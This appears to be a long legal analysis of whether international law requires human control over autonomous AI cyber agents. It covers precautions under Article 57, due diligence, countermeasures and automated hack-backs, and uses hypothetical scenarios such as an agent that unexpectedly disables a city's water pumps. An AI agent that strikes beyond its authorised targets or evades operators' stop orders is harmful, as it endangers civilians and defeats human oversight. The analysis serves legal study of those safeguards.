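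The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is firmer. According to Sari, the paper accepts that machines may perform technical tasks but says that deciding whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes". One reason it gives is that the status of people and objects depends on context and values, which nobody can reduce to a formula. Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council in November that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

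Jensen answers that the phrase in Article 57 was meant to spread responsibility widely. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and several other states complained that the phrase might burden junior soldiers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, but the great majority wanted one provision to cover everyone from the high command to an officer in close combat. On this reading, the phrase also covers commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle, so people remain responsible even if no person picks the target.

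He illustrates this with a scenario from Merel Ekelhof, a specialist in military targeting. A fighter pilot flies to a target in bad weather and cannot see it. The pilot trusts the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance, and does not gather intelligence or perform a legal analysis. Attacks like this are routine, so the law evidently does not require the person who releases the weapon to judge the target.

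But in that scenario a targeting cell, which included a lawyer, had reviewed the particular target before the pilot took off. Jensen also takes a passage from the *Tallinn Manual* about a cyber operator who attacks without knowing what the target is. There too someone has judged the target, since the operator follows instructions to hit a predetermined part of a network. These examples show that many people can share the duty, but not that it can be performed when no human judges the particular target, as would happen with A's new agent.

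A better argument is that the text identifies who owes the duty and leaves them free to choose their tools, just as a law that requires taxpayers to work out what they owe does not forbid them to use a calculator. Tim McFarland, who also stresses control exercised ahead of time in his account of autonomy, finds no explicit requirement that a human carry out the steps of targeting directly rather than through software. Marco Sassòli, a leading authority on this law, agrees that its rules address humans, but thinks planners may be far from the attack in time and place if they set the parameters and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them.

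Sari also cites the French text, whose phrase "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque" he thinks is not confined to natural persons, unlike the English and Spanish versions. This is weak support, because the drafters in 1977 were arguing about generals and lieutenants. The argument about tools works just as well if the words mean only people.

The ICRC could reply that the question of whether harm is "excessive", unlike the amount of a tax bill, has no correct answer. If so, a planner who relies on software to answer it has delegated a judgement as well as a calculation. This is the real disagreement between the two sides, and the words "those who plan or decide" do not resolve it.

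Kurosaki argues that the human-centred reading is "merely a product of the history" of the law and that lawyers should explore an alternative. Courts and armies have judged proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done. Kurosaki does not think the principle is tied to commanders, and he would allow standards suited to autonomous systems. Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that protects people under the principles of humanity where no specific rule does. Kurosaki replies that the clause's purpose is to protect civilians and fighters, so it supports using any machine that protects them better.

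The law assumes a human commander. That may well be an accident of history, but most rules are products of history, and they bind states until states change them. Kurosaki's call to explore an alternative reads more like a proposal for reform than a description of existing law.

It is also a minority position. In *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a July 2026 JURIST commentary, Elliot Winter quotes McFarland's view that no rules "necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines" and places it outside the prevailing weight of scholarly and diplomatic opinion. That opinion may indicate where the law is heading. But McFarland's claim is modest, and a critic would have to identify a rule that does preclude such reliance.

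### The problem of the target nobody has picked yet

Sari's main objection to the ICRC concerns timing. If only people may make the legal assessments, and nobody intervenes after launch, then people must make all of them beforehand. The ICRC accepts this, and wants those responsible to assess, when they activate the weapon, every strike it might make throughout its area and period of operation.

Sari thinks this is impossible, because the duty to verify applies to the particular object that the weapon will hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives is not enough if the object on the sensor is a lorry. When the weapon picks its own targets, there is no particular object to verify at launch. He therefore argues that the ICRC must either conclude that no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which it does not believe, or drop the claim that people may never delegate a legal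 assessment.

The choice is less stark for simple weapons. Sari describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known air-defence systems and dives on a match. It aborts the attack if the radar switches off. People have already decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and how certain the match must be. The ICRC could call the weapon's remaining work a technical task, while Sari would call it part of the legal duty because verifying a target involves both fact and law. They would disagree mostly about the label.

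His second example, the SPICE-250, is a guided bomb that recognises targets by features it has learned from examples. Sari imagines a version that searches for several kinds of target and ranks what it finds. The learned features stand in for the legally relevant ones, so the bomb's reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. A's agent is more like this bomb than like the Harpy. It might learn that certain control software usually indicates a military depot, and then come across a civilian airport that uses the same product. The agent also weighs fighters against heating, which is not plausibly a technical task.

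### If the machine obeys the law better than people do

Much of the resistance to Jensen's view comes from a belief that machines lack something essential. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds this belief central to nearly every critique, including the claim that machines will never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. He disputes such critiques. Bo (2025), on the other side, rejects treating humans and autonomous weapons as rivals and comparing their errors. Her objection has some merit, because people always design and launch the weapon, and a state that uses one may get both human and machine errors.

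Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, concede for the sake of argument that machines could follow the law more precisely than soldiers, but they still object to autonomous weapons. The law of war permits force against lawful targets but does not require it, and people sometimes show mercy that the law does not demand. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that an autonomous weapon would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows.

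A could instruct its agent to spare some lawful targets, though the restraint would then come from a rule written in advance, not from a person who faced the case and decided not to attack. The objection is also strongest where lives are at stake and weaker where the agent burns out pumps. It matters more for Jensen that these two critics come close to admitting that Article 57 does not already require meaningful human control. They describe it as a new and potentially revolutionary legal requirement, with some support in the general principles of the law of armed conflict and more in human rights law.

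### What people would still have to know

Jensen concludes that Article 57 is no obstacle to autonomous weapons, including cyber weapons, "provided such systems are subject to a rigorous weapons review", and that reviewers must keep examining any system that goes on learning. For clause after clause, he finds that the software must be capable of applying the rule and that a review must establish that it is, so people have to assess the software but no longer have to judge the target themselves.

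He probably cannot avoid this. Since luck is no defence, A's people need grounds at launch to expect that the agent will check its targets correctly. A could use a second program to check the first, but then someone would need grounds for trusting the second.

The clause on means and methods leads to the same point more directly. Even if the agent chooses every technique it uses, A's commanders have to decide between the agent, a team of human hackers and perhaps a missile, and they must take feasible precautions in making that choice. Sari accepts that if people could feasibly verify targets with more confidence than a machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, all else being equal. By the same reasoning, a state might have to use the software if it did better. In either case, someone has to compare the options, which requires knowing how often the agent errs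 and in what conditions.

Sari allows that people might check nothing after launch. Software could do all the verification if human checking would slow an attack so much that its military advantage disappeared, provided the software was reliable enough and the benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that a party cannot excuse missing precautions by pointing to time pressure it deliberately created. The two positions are compatible if the enemy sets the pace, as with an incoming missile, but they conflict if the attacker simply prefers to move fast, as would probably be the case in an operation against fuel depots that takes weeks to prepare.

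Jensen's view therefore still requires some human understanding, but less than Lewis's does. Software can do much of the work of learning about a target, but people still need a reason to trust it. Lewis would have required A's people to know, before the first attack, that the depot shared a server with a city's water pumps. On Jensen's view, they could have launched without knowing that if they had good reason to believe the agent would discover it and leave the pumps alone.

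Human Rights Watch holds that a state cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not sufficiently understand, and Jensen could accept most of that. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The two sides therefore share a fair amount of common ground about what people must know before they launch, even though they disagree about who may judge a target.

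Jensen may rely too heavily on the legal review. He admits that states do not always observe the duty to conduct one, and a state might never review an agent that it does not class as a weapon. Even a rigorous reviewer usually examines software before anyone has chosen a network for it, and can vouch for its behaviour only on networks like those in the tests. If B's network is different, someone in A's command has to realise this before launch, which requires knowledge of both the agent and the network.

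## The view that human control is owed in degrees set by context

A lawyer can conclude that somebody usually has to supervise the software without deciding whether Article 57 reserves legal judgements for people. Attackers must do whatever is practically possible to spare civilians. They can often have a person watch the software and be able to stop it, and sometimes nothing else would prevent the harm. A state then owes human control for the same reason that it owes good intelligence or a careful choice of weapon, even if no separate rule requires it.

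The international lawyer Marta Stroppa has done much to develop this position. In 2023 she pointed out that discussions of cyber operations, AI and autonomous weapons had proceeded separately, although two UN groups had acknowledged that the subjects might overlap. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities in the use of force and conduct of hostilities*, Stroppa (2024) argues that states can lawfully use autonomous cyber capabilities only for tailored, predetermined operations in closed and predictable environments. For other uses, she proposes that states retain some human control as part of their due diligence. How much control they need depends on the software's design, the circumstances in which they deploy it and its operating environment.

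### Duties of care around an attack

A state that owes due diligence may choose its own means of preventing harm, but it has to make greater efforts as the danger grows. Lawyers developed the idea in the nineteenth century, mainly in disputes about neutrality and harm to foreigners. Several duties in the law of armed conflict now depend on it.

The broadest duty comes from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to respect the law and to ensure respect for it. The state's own forces must comply, and if they do not, it is generally no defence that the state tried to make them. The duty to ensure respect also covers people whose acts do not count as the state's, but for them the state is only required to try to secure compliance. According to the ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025), states must try to prevent violations by all civilians within their jurisdiction, including hackers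 and technology companies' staff. They can start by teaching these people the law and demanding that they respect it. If State A supplied its fuel-depot agent to an ally, it would also have to monitor how the ally used it, and restrict or stop the supply if the ally broke the law.

For its own operations, A has to train its commanders and give them access to lawyers and engineers who know the software. This preparation is separate from supervising the agent while it runs, but a supervisor can do little good without it.

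The duty of legal review matters here because reviewers can approve software on conditions. They might approve A's agent for unsupervised use on isolated networks, but allow it on shared ones only if an operator can stop it. They must consider normal or expected uses, though not every conceivable misuse. One published review method for such software has nine steps, but even a thorough review goes out of date when the software changes. The ICRC thinks a state must conduct a new review if machine learning alters how a weapon selects or engages targets. The Lieber Institute's *New Technologies, Armed Conflict, and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats legal review as one part of oversight that lasts as long as the capability does. Under this approach, contracts, audits and continuing access to information would bring reviewers back whenever somebody retrained the system or used it in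 an unexpected setting.

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires the side that may come under attack, as far as feasible, to keep its military objectives apart from the civilians under its control and to protect those civilians from the dangers of military operations. On a computer network, this could mean disconnecting military systems from the internet, keeping backups and helping civilian companies to secure their machines. If State B had kept its fuel depot off a server that also ran a city's water pumps, A's agent would have been much less likely to reach the pumps, and A would have had less need for a person to watch it. B's failure does not excuse A, however, because under the Protocol the attacker's duties expressly remain in force when the other side neglects its own.

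The ICRC and its partners are also designing a digital emblem, a cryptographically secured mark that hospitals and other specially protected bodies could use to identify their systems. Autonomous software could read the mark and avoid those systems without human supervision. This would protect only civilians whose systems carried the mark, and a water company might not qualify.

### Precautions in attack

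Most of the case for human control rests on Article 57. Its duty of constant care would apply if State A sent software to corrupt the data State B uses to train an AI targeting system. The corruption itself hurts nobody, but if it made State B's weapons strike indiscriminately, State A's commander would have failed to take constant care.

Before an attack, planners need to map the military network and the civilian systems connected to it. Software can do some of this, but people should, where possible, compare its results with information from outside the network. Scanning the depot would not have revealed the water pumps, but A's planners would have learned about them from the contractor's customer list.

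Planners can then add operational constraints, most of which come from the debate about physical autonomous weapons. The table sorts them by what they govern and applies them to the attack on the depot.

| What the constraint governs | How A could have used it |
|---|---|
| The task | burn out fuel pumps, but leave safety systems alone |
| The surroundings | act only on pumps that match a technical description of the depot's |
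| The conditions of use | shut down after 72 hours, or if the software malfunctions |
| People's ability to intervene | obey a stop order at any time, and learn nothing new after launch |

In *Handle with Care*, Coco and Dias (2023) apply due diligence to AI more generally. Their suggestions include shutting the system down when a critical safety feature degrades, giving operators a safe way to take over, and requiring a minimum level of accuracy before the system acts. They also suggest that developers train the system to prioritize data they consider particularly reliable.

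Planners design these limits for the dangers they foresee. In the original attack, A had an address list, a time limit and an officer who could stop the agent, but still cut off a city's water. The ICRC does not think a built-in safeguard such as a self-deactivation mechanism fulfils the duty of precaution by itself. A commander's advance instructions do not fulfil it either, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch.

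A person or a program therefore has to notice when the facts change and decide whether the attack may continue. Jensen would let software do this if it performed well enough. The due diligence argument depends on the assumption that software cannot yet reliably judge whether a doubtful object is military or whether civilian harm has become excessive. If so, a person able to intervene may be the only precaution left.

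This is an assumption about current technology, and it could become outdated. AISI tested whether AI models could break into simulated networks that no security team was defending, and did not measure how well the models judge civilian harm. If software came to judge civilian harm better than people do, the duty of care might require a state to rely on it. This follows from treating human control as a precaution, though someone who thinks that only humans may apply the law would find it unacceptable.

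To count as a precaution, control must also be likely to reduce the harm. A's officer was watching the depot and could not have seen the danger to the water supply. If the agent had displayed the names of the server's other customers and paused before issuing its command, the same officer might have prevented the harm. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen, perhaps through automation bias, does not protect anyone. Stroppa therefore thinks human control has to be informed, which requires trained operators and software they can understand.

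It is less clear how much of this is already law. Stroppa's thesis proposes that the law should come to require human control, though she derives this requirement from duties that states already have. If A could easily have given its officer a useful way to stop the agent, and this would have saved the city's water, its failure to do so would probably breach Article 57 as it stands. Sari, who is willing to let software verify targets, accepts similar reasoning about human checks. But a rule requiring some human control whenever states use such software would be new, because supervision sometimes protects nobody. In peacetime, even the underlying duty is uncertain, since states have treated due diligence in cyberspace as a voluntary norm in UN discussions.

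### From one standard for every attack to control that varies

The idea that human control should vary with context developed in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. At their first expert meeting, in 2014, the campaign group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control". The term initially meant a single standard that people would have to meet in every individual attack. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records broad agreement among government experts that people must retain "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but less clarity beyond that.

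The single standard proved hard to apply because experts disagreed about what made control meaningful and the weapons varied too much. A warship's automatic gun may have seconds to shoot down a missile over open sea, while a drone may spend an hour looking for military vehicles in a town. If the standard required a person to study each target, it would rule out the gun, which poses little danger to civilians. If it only required a person to watch and be ready to stop the weapon, it would demand too little of the drone's operator.

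What counts as a single attack is unclear when the weapon is software. An agent that burns out forty pumps in two seconds might have carried out one attack or forty. The ICRC, discussing physical weapons, treats each selection and engagement of a target as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. For the pumps, this could mean forty attacks that all began with the same human decision. Nobody could control each one separately in two seconds, but a person could have assessed them together beforehand.

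Participants in the UN talks gradually turned to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This standard suits the gun and the drone better, but a state can also more easily claim to have met it, because almost any arrangement can seem appropriate to its context if nobody specifies which features of the context matter.

Stroppa's three factors partly do this. Software that follows fixed instructions usually needs less supervision than AI that adapts, because people can predict what it may do. A planned attack on a target that people have already checked needs someone to resolve doubts, update the proportionality assessment and cancel the attack if necessary. An unplanned attack needs a person throughout, because no one has yet made the basic legal judgements. A changing environment requires more control than a stable one, because an assessment made at launch may soon be wrong.

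The distinction between fixed instructions and AI is only a rough guide. A simple program that copies itself across unfamiliar networks could have less predictable effects than an AI agent confined to one machine. The factors also have no assigned weights. If A spent months planning an AI attack on a small and stable network, the type of software would be a reason for close supervision, but the planning and the environment would not. It seems sensible to let one troubling factor justify more control, because any one of them could make the assessment at launch wrong, but commanders would still have to decide how much control to add.

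### An isolated radar and a shared data centre

B has an early-warning radar on an uninhabited mountain. Its cooling system runs on a network with no connection outside the station. A writes a short program that looks for one model of cooling controller, checks its settings against those of this radar and, if everything matches, turns off the fans until the electronics overheat. Otherwise, it does nothing. The program deletes itself after ten days. An agent of A's intelligence service will carry it into the station on a memory stick. A's commander has confirmed that the radar is a military objective and that only soldiers work there.

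Under the due diligence argument, this attack could be acceptable without real-time control, but only under demanding conditions. People must have validated the target beforehand, and the software must be able to recognise it easily from technical data. The network must have no connection to civilian infrastructure and must be so stable that planners can be certain the attack will not harm civilians. The program must be predictable, reliable and explainable, and it must suspend or abort the attack if there is doubt. Some lawyers think Stuxnet, which had a narrow target and an expiry date, would have met these conditions if a state had used it in an armed conflict.

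The law on proportionality tolerates some civilian harm, so these conditions would be too strict as a test of lawfulness. They make more sense as a description of operations in which a supervisor would have nothing useful to do. Supervision would also be difficult, because the isolation that protects civilians leaves A with no connection through which to send a stop order.

Few operations will meet the conditions, because most networks serve both soldiers and civilians. Suppose A's army orders its ammunition through a commercial data centre that also handles emergency calls for two provinces. An AI agent guarding the army's systems there finds an intruder deleting orders and traces the connection to a server in B. The server belongs to a clinic, which doesn't know that B's hackers have taken it over. The agent could close the connection, cut the army's machines off from the data centre, or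 enter and wipe the clinic's server.

The last option needs close control on all three factors. The agent uses AI, it is reacting to an intrusion nobody planned for, and it works on busy networks that change constantly. If wiping the server counts as an attack, somebody must first decide whether the hackers have turned the server into a military objective and whether the clinic's special protection still applies. That person must also weigh the loss of patients' records against the benefit of saving the orders. On this view, a person must keep control throughout such an attack and be able to suspend or cancel it.

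The agent's other options may need less supervision, so the degree of control could vary within a single response. Closing a connection to A's own machine is hardly an attack, so A could let the agent do this alone. Cutting off the army's machines might disrupt emergency calls, and Article 58 requires A to protect its own civilians, so the agent might have to alert an officer first. It would need the officer's approval before entering anyone else's system.

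In peacetime, A would also have to establish that the intrusion justified a response. Stroppa (2023), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, says autonomous software currently seems unable to tell whether an operation broke international law, identify the state responsible, or calibrate a necessary and proportionate reply. She would still cautiously allow states to use it for retorsion, which covers unfriendly but lawful acts such as blocking B's access to A's public websites. Haataja, in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, warns that incorrect assessments could have unintended effects and escalate a conflict.

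### When there is no time for control

The data-centre case also shows a weakness in the argument. Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. Suppose the intruder needs four seconds to delete the orders and the duty officer needs two minutes to understand the alert. A could claim that human control was not feasible and that it therefore owed none. The faster a state made its software, the less supervision it would have to provide, even though a fast agent can do a lot of damage before anyone notices a mistake.

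The ICRC, however, writing about physical weapons, says that an attacker must also consider the precautions that would be feasible with a different weapon or method. If a weapon strikes too quickly for anyone to intervene, the attacker may have to choose a slower one that allows intervention, provided that using it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. The law may require this even when both weapons are autonomous.

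This reply works well for software. A decided long before the intrusion whether its agent would be able to wipe foreign servers. It could have let the agent close connections within a fraction of a second but let only an officer order a strike back. Human Rights Watch's warning about self-imposed time pressure supports this conclusion.

But the reply holds only if a workable alternative exists. If closing the connection did nothing because the intruder had already planted code on the army's machines, the only way to save the orders might be to disable, within seconds, the server controlling that code. Military considerations help determine what is feasible, and the ICRC says only that the rules "may" require a different weapon. A state that had looked in good faith for a slower method and found none that worked would probably not breach Article 57 merely because nobody could supervise the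 strike.

The prohibitions on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks would still apply, because they do not depend on what precautions are feasible. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate, for example, to activate an autonomous weapon against enemy military vehicles without knowing whether other objects could also trigger a strike. If A authorised its agent to wipe whatever server an intrusion seemed to come from, without knowing what else those servers might do, a shortage of time would be no defence. A would have to learn enough in advance to keep the agent's strikes within the law, or withhold the authority to strike.

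## The view that safeguards before and after can permit machine-speed responses

Article 57 applies only in armed conflict, but a defender in peacetime may have just as little time to respond. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes autonomous AI agents as increasingly prevalent in cyberspace, so more defenders will probably face intruders that don't wait for human approval.

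Peter Margulies, an American law professor, argues in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (2020) that software may lawfully respond to an attack within seconds, without human supervision, if the state takes care before and after the response. The state must prepare before it is attacked, and afterwards it must repair what it has broken and work out what went wrong.

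The hard case is an automatic hack-back, which, unlike a firewall, acts outside the defender's own network against the computers behind the intrusion. Suppose State A and State B are at peace, and B's intelligence service breaks into the computers of A's tax authority and starts deleting tax returns. A's defensive software closes each connection it finds, but the intruder keeps opening new ones. The software has traced the commands to a server in B and could disable it within a second, but A's duty officer would need several minutes to understand the alert.

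### Care before and after the response

Margulies places limited trust in the software because a small change in its input can produce a large error, its training data may be biased, and people may be unable to explain its output. One of his examples is a medical program that classed pneumonia patients as low risk if they also had asthma. Most of these patients had done well because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, but the program did not account for that care. A cyber agent could make a similar error if its training data came from analysts who habitually blamed one country for intrusions.

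Margulies's first precaution is reconnaissance. A would have to map B's networks long before any intrusion, because software that first encountered them in a crisis would be "flying blind". A could also set up honey pots, decoy files that attract intruders and reveal their methods. Most lawyers think international law does not prohibit peacetime spying as such. Margulies goes further and would require it, where feasible, of a state that intends to use autonomous software. In his main example, a state plants software inside a rival's government networks to observe them and, if the rival attacks, to respond with an attack of similar scale. Because the software is already inside the rival's systems, it can also help identify the attacker.

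If A could not carry out this reconnaissance, and so could not be reasonably certain that its software would avoid excessive harm, Margulies would presume that using the software was disproportionate. His approach therefore requires a good deal of human understanding, which A's people must acquire in advance.

The second precaution is coordination, in which several systems check one another. B might disguise a government network by altering unused parts of its code, so that A's agent could not tell it from a civilian one. A trick that defeats one method is less likely to defeat another that works differently. Margulies compares relying on one system to the Boeing 737 Max, whose software pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes after a faulty warning from a single sensor. However, the safeguard depends on the systems having different weaknesses. Two agents that run on the same language model,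 or learn from the same intelligence reports, may well attribute an attack to the same wrong country.

After the response, A would have to help repair any damage to bystanders where feasible, usually by supplying a software patch. If A did not want to deal with an adversary directly, a neutral body modelled on the ICRC could pass the patch on. Margulies would let prompt repair reduce the harm that counts against A when others judge proportionality, but losses suffered before the patch arrived would still count.

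The last precaution is to review the software's performance regularly. Reviewers would need to be independent of the chain of command and have help from civilian engineers. If the software had struck a civilian network, they could vary its inputs to find out what caused the error. A would then have to act on their findings. This goes further than the Article 36 review of new weapons, which takes place before use and does not cover countermeasures.

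In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) agree with Margulies that states should be able to audit what the software did. They also call for explicit thresholds at which a person must intervene, which Margulies does not. Under their approach, A might let its software close connections on its own but require approval before it acted on a server abroad.

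### The leeway a careful state would earn

If a state takes these precautions, Margulies would give it a "margin of appreciation". The term comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which allows governments some latitude in how they apply certain rights. Here, A's response could somewhat exceed the injury A suffered without being disproportionate.

Margulies finds support in the *Air Service* arbitration of 1978. France had stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on its route from San Francisco to Paris. In response, the American government threatened to halt Air France's service between Paris and Los Angeles. The tribunal held that this threat was not "clearly disproportionate", because states can judge proportionality only by approximation. Margulies infers that a response may slightly exceed the injury. He reasons that if the two had to match exactly,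 cautious states would respond too weakly to persuade anyone to stop.

The leeway has limits. If B had damaged machinery at one of A's defence plants, Margulies would allow A, in self-defence, to strike the control systems of several defence plants in B, but not to destroy B's whole power grid.

Margulies acknowledges that only part of this is existing law. The law of armed conflict expressly requires precautions, and self-defence and countermeasures must already be proportionate. He also thinks a state can already cite its precautions as evidence that a response was proportionate. In his view, the law is moving towards a separate duty to take precautions in peacetime. He cites the *Tallinn Manual*'s call for "considerable care" in countermeasures and a passage in the Pentagon's manual against causing civilians unnecessary inconvenience, though another specialist regards that passage as American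 policy.

The four specific precautions are largely proposals, as is the requirement that a state take them to qualify for the margin. Margulies concedes that repair is the least practicable of the four and the furthest from current law, and suggests that the other three might be enough.

*Air Service* gives Margulies modest support. The tribunal was judging a threat in a trade dispute that two governments had taken to arbitration, and it accepted a rough match between their measures. It did not have to consider damage to a country that had done nothing wrong. Margulies would extend the margin to some harm in neutral states, but it is hard to see why State B's violation should give State A any latitude towards State C.

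### Whether autonomy changes the rules

Michael Schmitt, general editor of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, concludes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020) that autonomy makes the facts harder to predict but hardly changes the law. He calls the resulting problems "dilemmas of fact, not law".

For example, a state can violate another state's sovereignty by causing certain effects on its territory, whether a person or a program caused them. Physical damage is enough if it is more than trivial, and on the prevailing view so is a permanent loss of function. Below that level, states disagree. According to Haataja, the French and Iranian positions suggest that any unauthorised entry is a violation, while New Zealand does not go that far. A state can also violate sovereignty without damaging anything, by interfering with a function that belongs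 to governments alone. Collecting taxes is a standard example, so B's deletion of the returns would almost certainly be a violation.

A violation of sovereignty does not depend on intent. Schmitt gives the example of a state that sends software to map a foreign system without wanting to harm it. If the software unexpectedly damages the system, the state has still violated sovereignty. Haataja similarly concludes that whether an operation breaches the ban on force depends on its scale and effects, and generally not on the attacker's intentions.

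Intervention differs because it requires coercion, which Schmitt defines as depriving another state of a choice it is entitled to make. Changing the vote count in an election is coercive, but spreading false stories beforehand is not necessarily so, since voters can still choose. Schmitt also gives the example of a state that uses ransomware against another country's only international port. This is intervention if the state wants to force the country to ship its goods through the attacker's own logistics network, but not if it only wants the ransom, even though the software and the damage could be identical.

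An accident therefore cannot amount to intervention. If software sent to steal vaccine research alarmed laboratories into closing for a week, the thieves would have slowed a country's pandemic response without trying to coerce that country. But Haataja points out that the relevant intention is the state's purpose, not the particular technical effects. Suppose the makers of Stuxnet had given an AI agent the goal of stopping Iran's uranium enrichment and left it to find a method. The operation would still have been intervention, even if they had neither foreseen nor understood the agent's method.

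In Schmitt's view, a hack-back will rarely be intervention, because B has no protected freedom to decide whether to attack A's networks. The main danger is that A violates the sovereignty of B or a third state without a legal excuse.

The law is unsettled on whether an honest mistake could serve as the excuse. Lawyers treat the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility as a reliable guide, and the Commission wrote that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it misjudges the situation. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed, but some would have excused a mistake that was honest and reasonable. The experts were more lenient about self-defence, because failing to answer an armed attack can be disastrous. The International Court of Justice seems to have taken a stricter view.

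Schmitt would generally hold a state responsible for its mistake, since otherwise the victim would have no right to reparation. He thinks this is especially appropriate for AI, because a state that exercises less control over an operation should bear more of the risk. Margulies's margin covers a response that turns out somewhat too large, but not one that disables the wrong country's server. If A does that, then on Schmitt's view it has broken the law, even if it did its reconnaissance first.

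### How much of a hack-back A could decide in advance

Disabling the server might violate B's sovereignty, so A would probably have to justify it as a countermeasure. The rules on countermeasures do not expressly require a person to make any of the decisions. In practice, though, a person has to decide anything that A could not settle beforehand and that its software cannot reliably determine at the time.

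Identifying the responsible state is the hardest part. The software can find the address of the server, but hackers route their commands through other people's machines and leave false clues. Even if the server belongs to a known group, A must establish that the group was part of B's government or acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Stroppa notes that the evidence may come from outside cyberspace and a computer may be unable to process it. Schmitt would require a relatively high degree of certainty. A can decide in advance what evidence would be enough, but it cannot know who will be behind the next intrusion, so for now a person would normally have to decide which state is responsible. An exception might be if A had already planted software in B's intelligence service and that software recorded the order for the intrusion.

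A must also be responding to a prior violation by B. A's lawyers can settle much of this question in advance by deciding that deleting tax returns counts as a violation, whereas copying them is probably only spying. The software then has to recognise which of the two is happening, and it can probably do so without a person if it waits until records have disappeared. It should not act merely because someone has broken in, since many states do not regard every intrusion as unlawful.

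Before taking countermeasures, an injured state must normally call on the other state to stop, give notice of what it intends to do and offer to negotiate. The Commission allows "urgent countermeasures" without that notice. Schmitt observes that France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States have gone further, rejecting notice where it would defeat the response or reveal a secret capability. Stroppa reads the exception narrowly and thinks A must still call on B to stop, even in an emergency, and must judge urgency case by case. If she is right, a person would usually have to act before the software could respond. In a long campaign, however, A could make its demand after the first wave of attacks and let the software respond to the next.

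Proportionality here requires the response to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". The software cannot predict in the first second how many returns B will delete, and Stroppa doubts that it could weigh the gravity of the injury against the harm from a response. But A could avoid most of the problem by setting a low ceiling in advance, such as blocking one server for ten minutes after the loss of a thousand returns, so that no one would need to weigh the two at the time. A person would have to decide on any larger response.

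A countermeasure should also be reversible as far as possible, and must end once B complies. A can choose a suitable method beforehand. Flooding the server with traffic stops it from working only while the flood lasts, whereas wiping it may destroy data permanently. Margulies adds that even a flood may cause permanent losses, for example if investors cannot sell shares as prices fall, and that an attacker with enough computers can keep one going for months. A time limit can prevent such a long flood, but the software may still continue after B has complied, so someone should be able to end the response early.

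Advance planning may not protect third states, because the intruder chooses which server to use. Suppose the server in B also runs the booking system of a hospital in C. The countermeasure excuses what A does to B, but not a violation of C's rights. A ten-minute interruption might be too slight to violate C's sovereignty, at least in the view of states that require a permanent loss of function. If the hospital's system never recovered, A would probably be responsible even if it could not have known about the hospital. A could require the software to leave any server with unidentified users to a person, but intruders could then protect themselves from automated responses by renting shared servers.

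A might therefore be able to automate a brief, reversible hack-back against a server it had already studied. It would still need to identify correctly who was using that server at the time.

### When no state is responsible, or the attack is much worse

Intruders often act without government backing, and states cannot take countermeasures against private criminals whose acts are not attributable to a state. The United States is nevertheless expanding operations against such groups. *The Line Between Defense and Offense Just Moved* (2026), an article by the security company Arctic Wolf, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 12 August directing officials to build a programme in which vetted companies would attack foreign criminal groups. The legal website Just Security reports that the memorandum forbids operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to reach the threshold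 of force, and warns that keeping an operation below such a threshold is difficult.

Staying below that threshold would not make the operations lawful. A company's acts count as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions. Schmitt considers software that activates when it detects crime and then breaks into the criminals' systems abroad. He says this violates the other country's sovereignty unless that country consents, because only that country may enforce the law there.

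The plea of necessity may offer a way around the problem of attribution, because it can excuse an operation even if A does not know who attacked it and even if the operation harms an innocent state. But A must face a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, have no other way to avert it, and avoid seriously impairing another state's essential interests. Losing electricity across the country in winter might qualify as such a peril, but losing some tax returns hardly would. France says that its government must make this decision case by case, and Schmitt thinks that a state would have to program the software very carefully. A standing instruction to invoke necessity is unsuitable because the plea is reserved for exceptional situations.

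If an intrusion amounted to an armed attack, A could defend itself by force, but normally only if nothing less would work. For an all-out attack on a power grid, Margulies would let A establish this beforehand by testing whether its firewalls and milder countermeasures could stop such an attack. If they failed the test, the software would not have to try each of them during a real attack before using force. He would not let A rely on advance testing if it had merely found suspicious emails at a power company, because A would then have time to warn staff and search the network.

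### The case against leaving the decision to software

Haataja examines a fictional defensive system called Chaos, which protects a state's government networks and infrastructure and can strike back abroad. To use force lawfully in self-defence, Chaos would have to attribute a cyber operation to another state and recognise it as an armed attack. It would also have to establish that blocking traffic or using diplomacy would not work, and then choose a proportionate level of force. Haataja accepts that engineers could program some of these judgements, and that the response could in principle be lawful if the state had authorised Chaos to make the judgements and Chaos made them correctly. But deciding that another state has launched an armed attack is partly political, and Haataja does not think anyone can program that decision.

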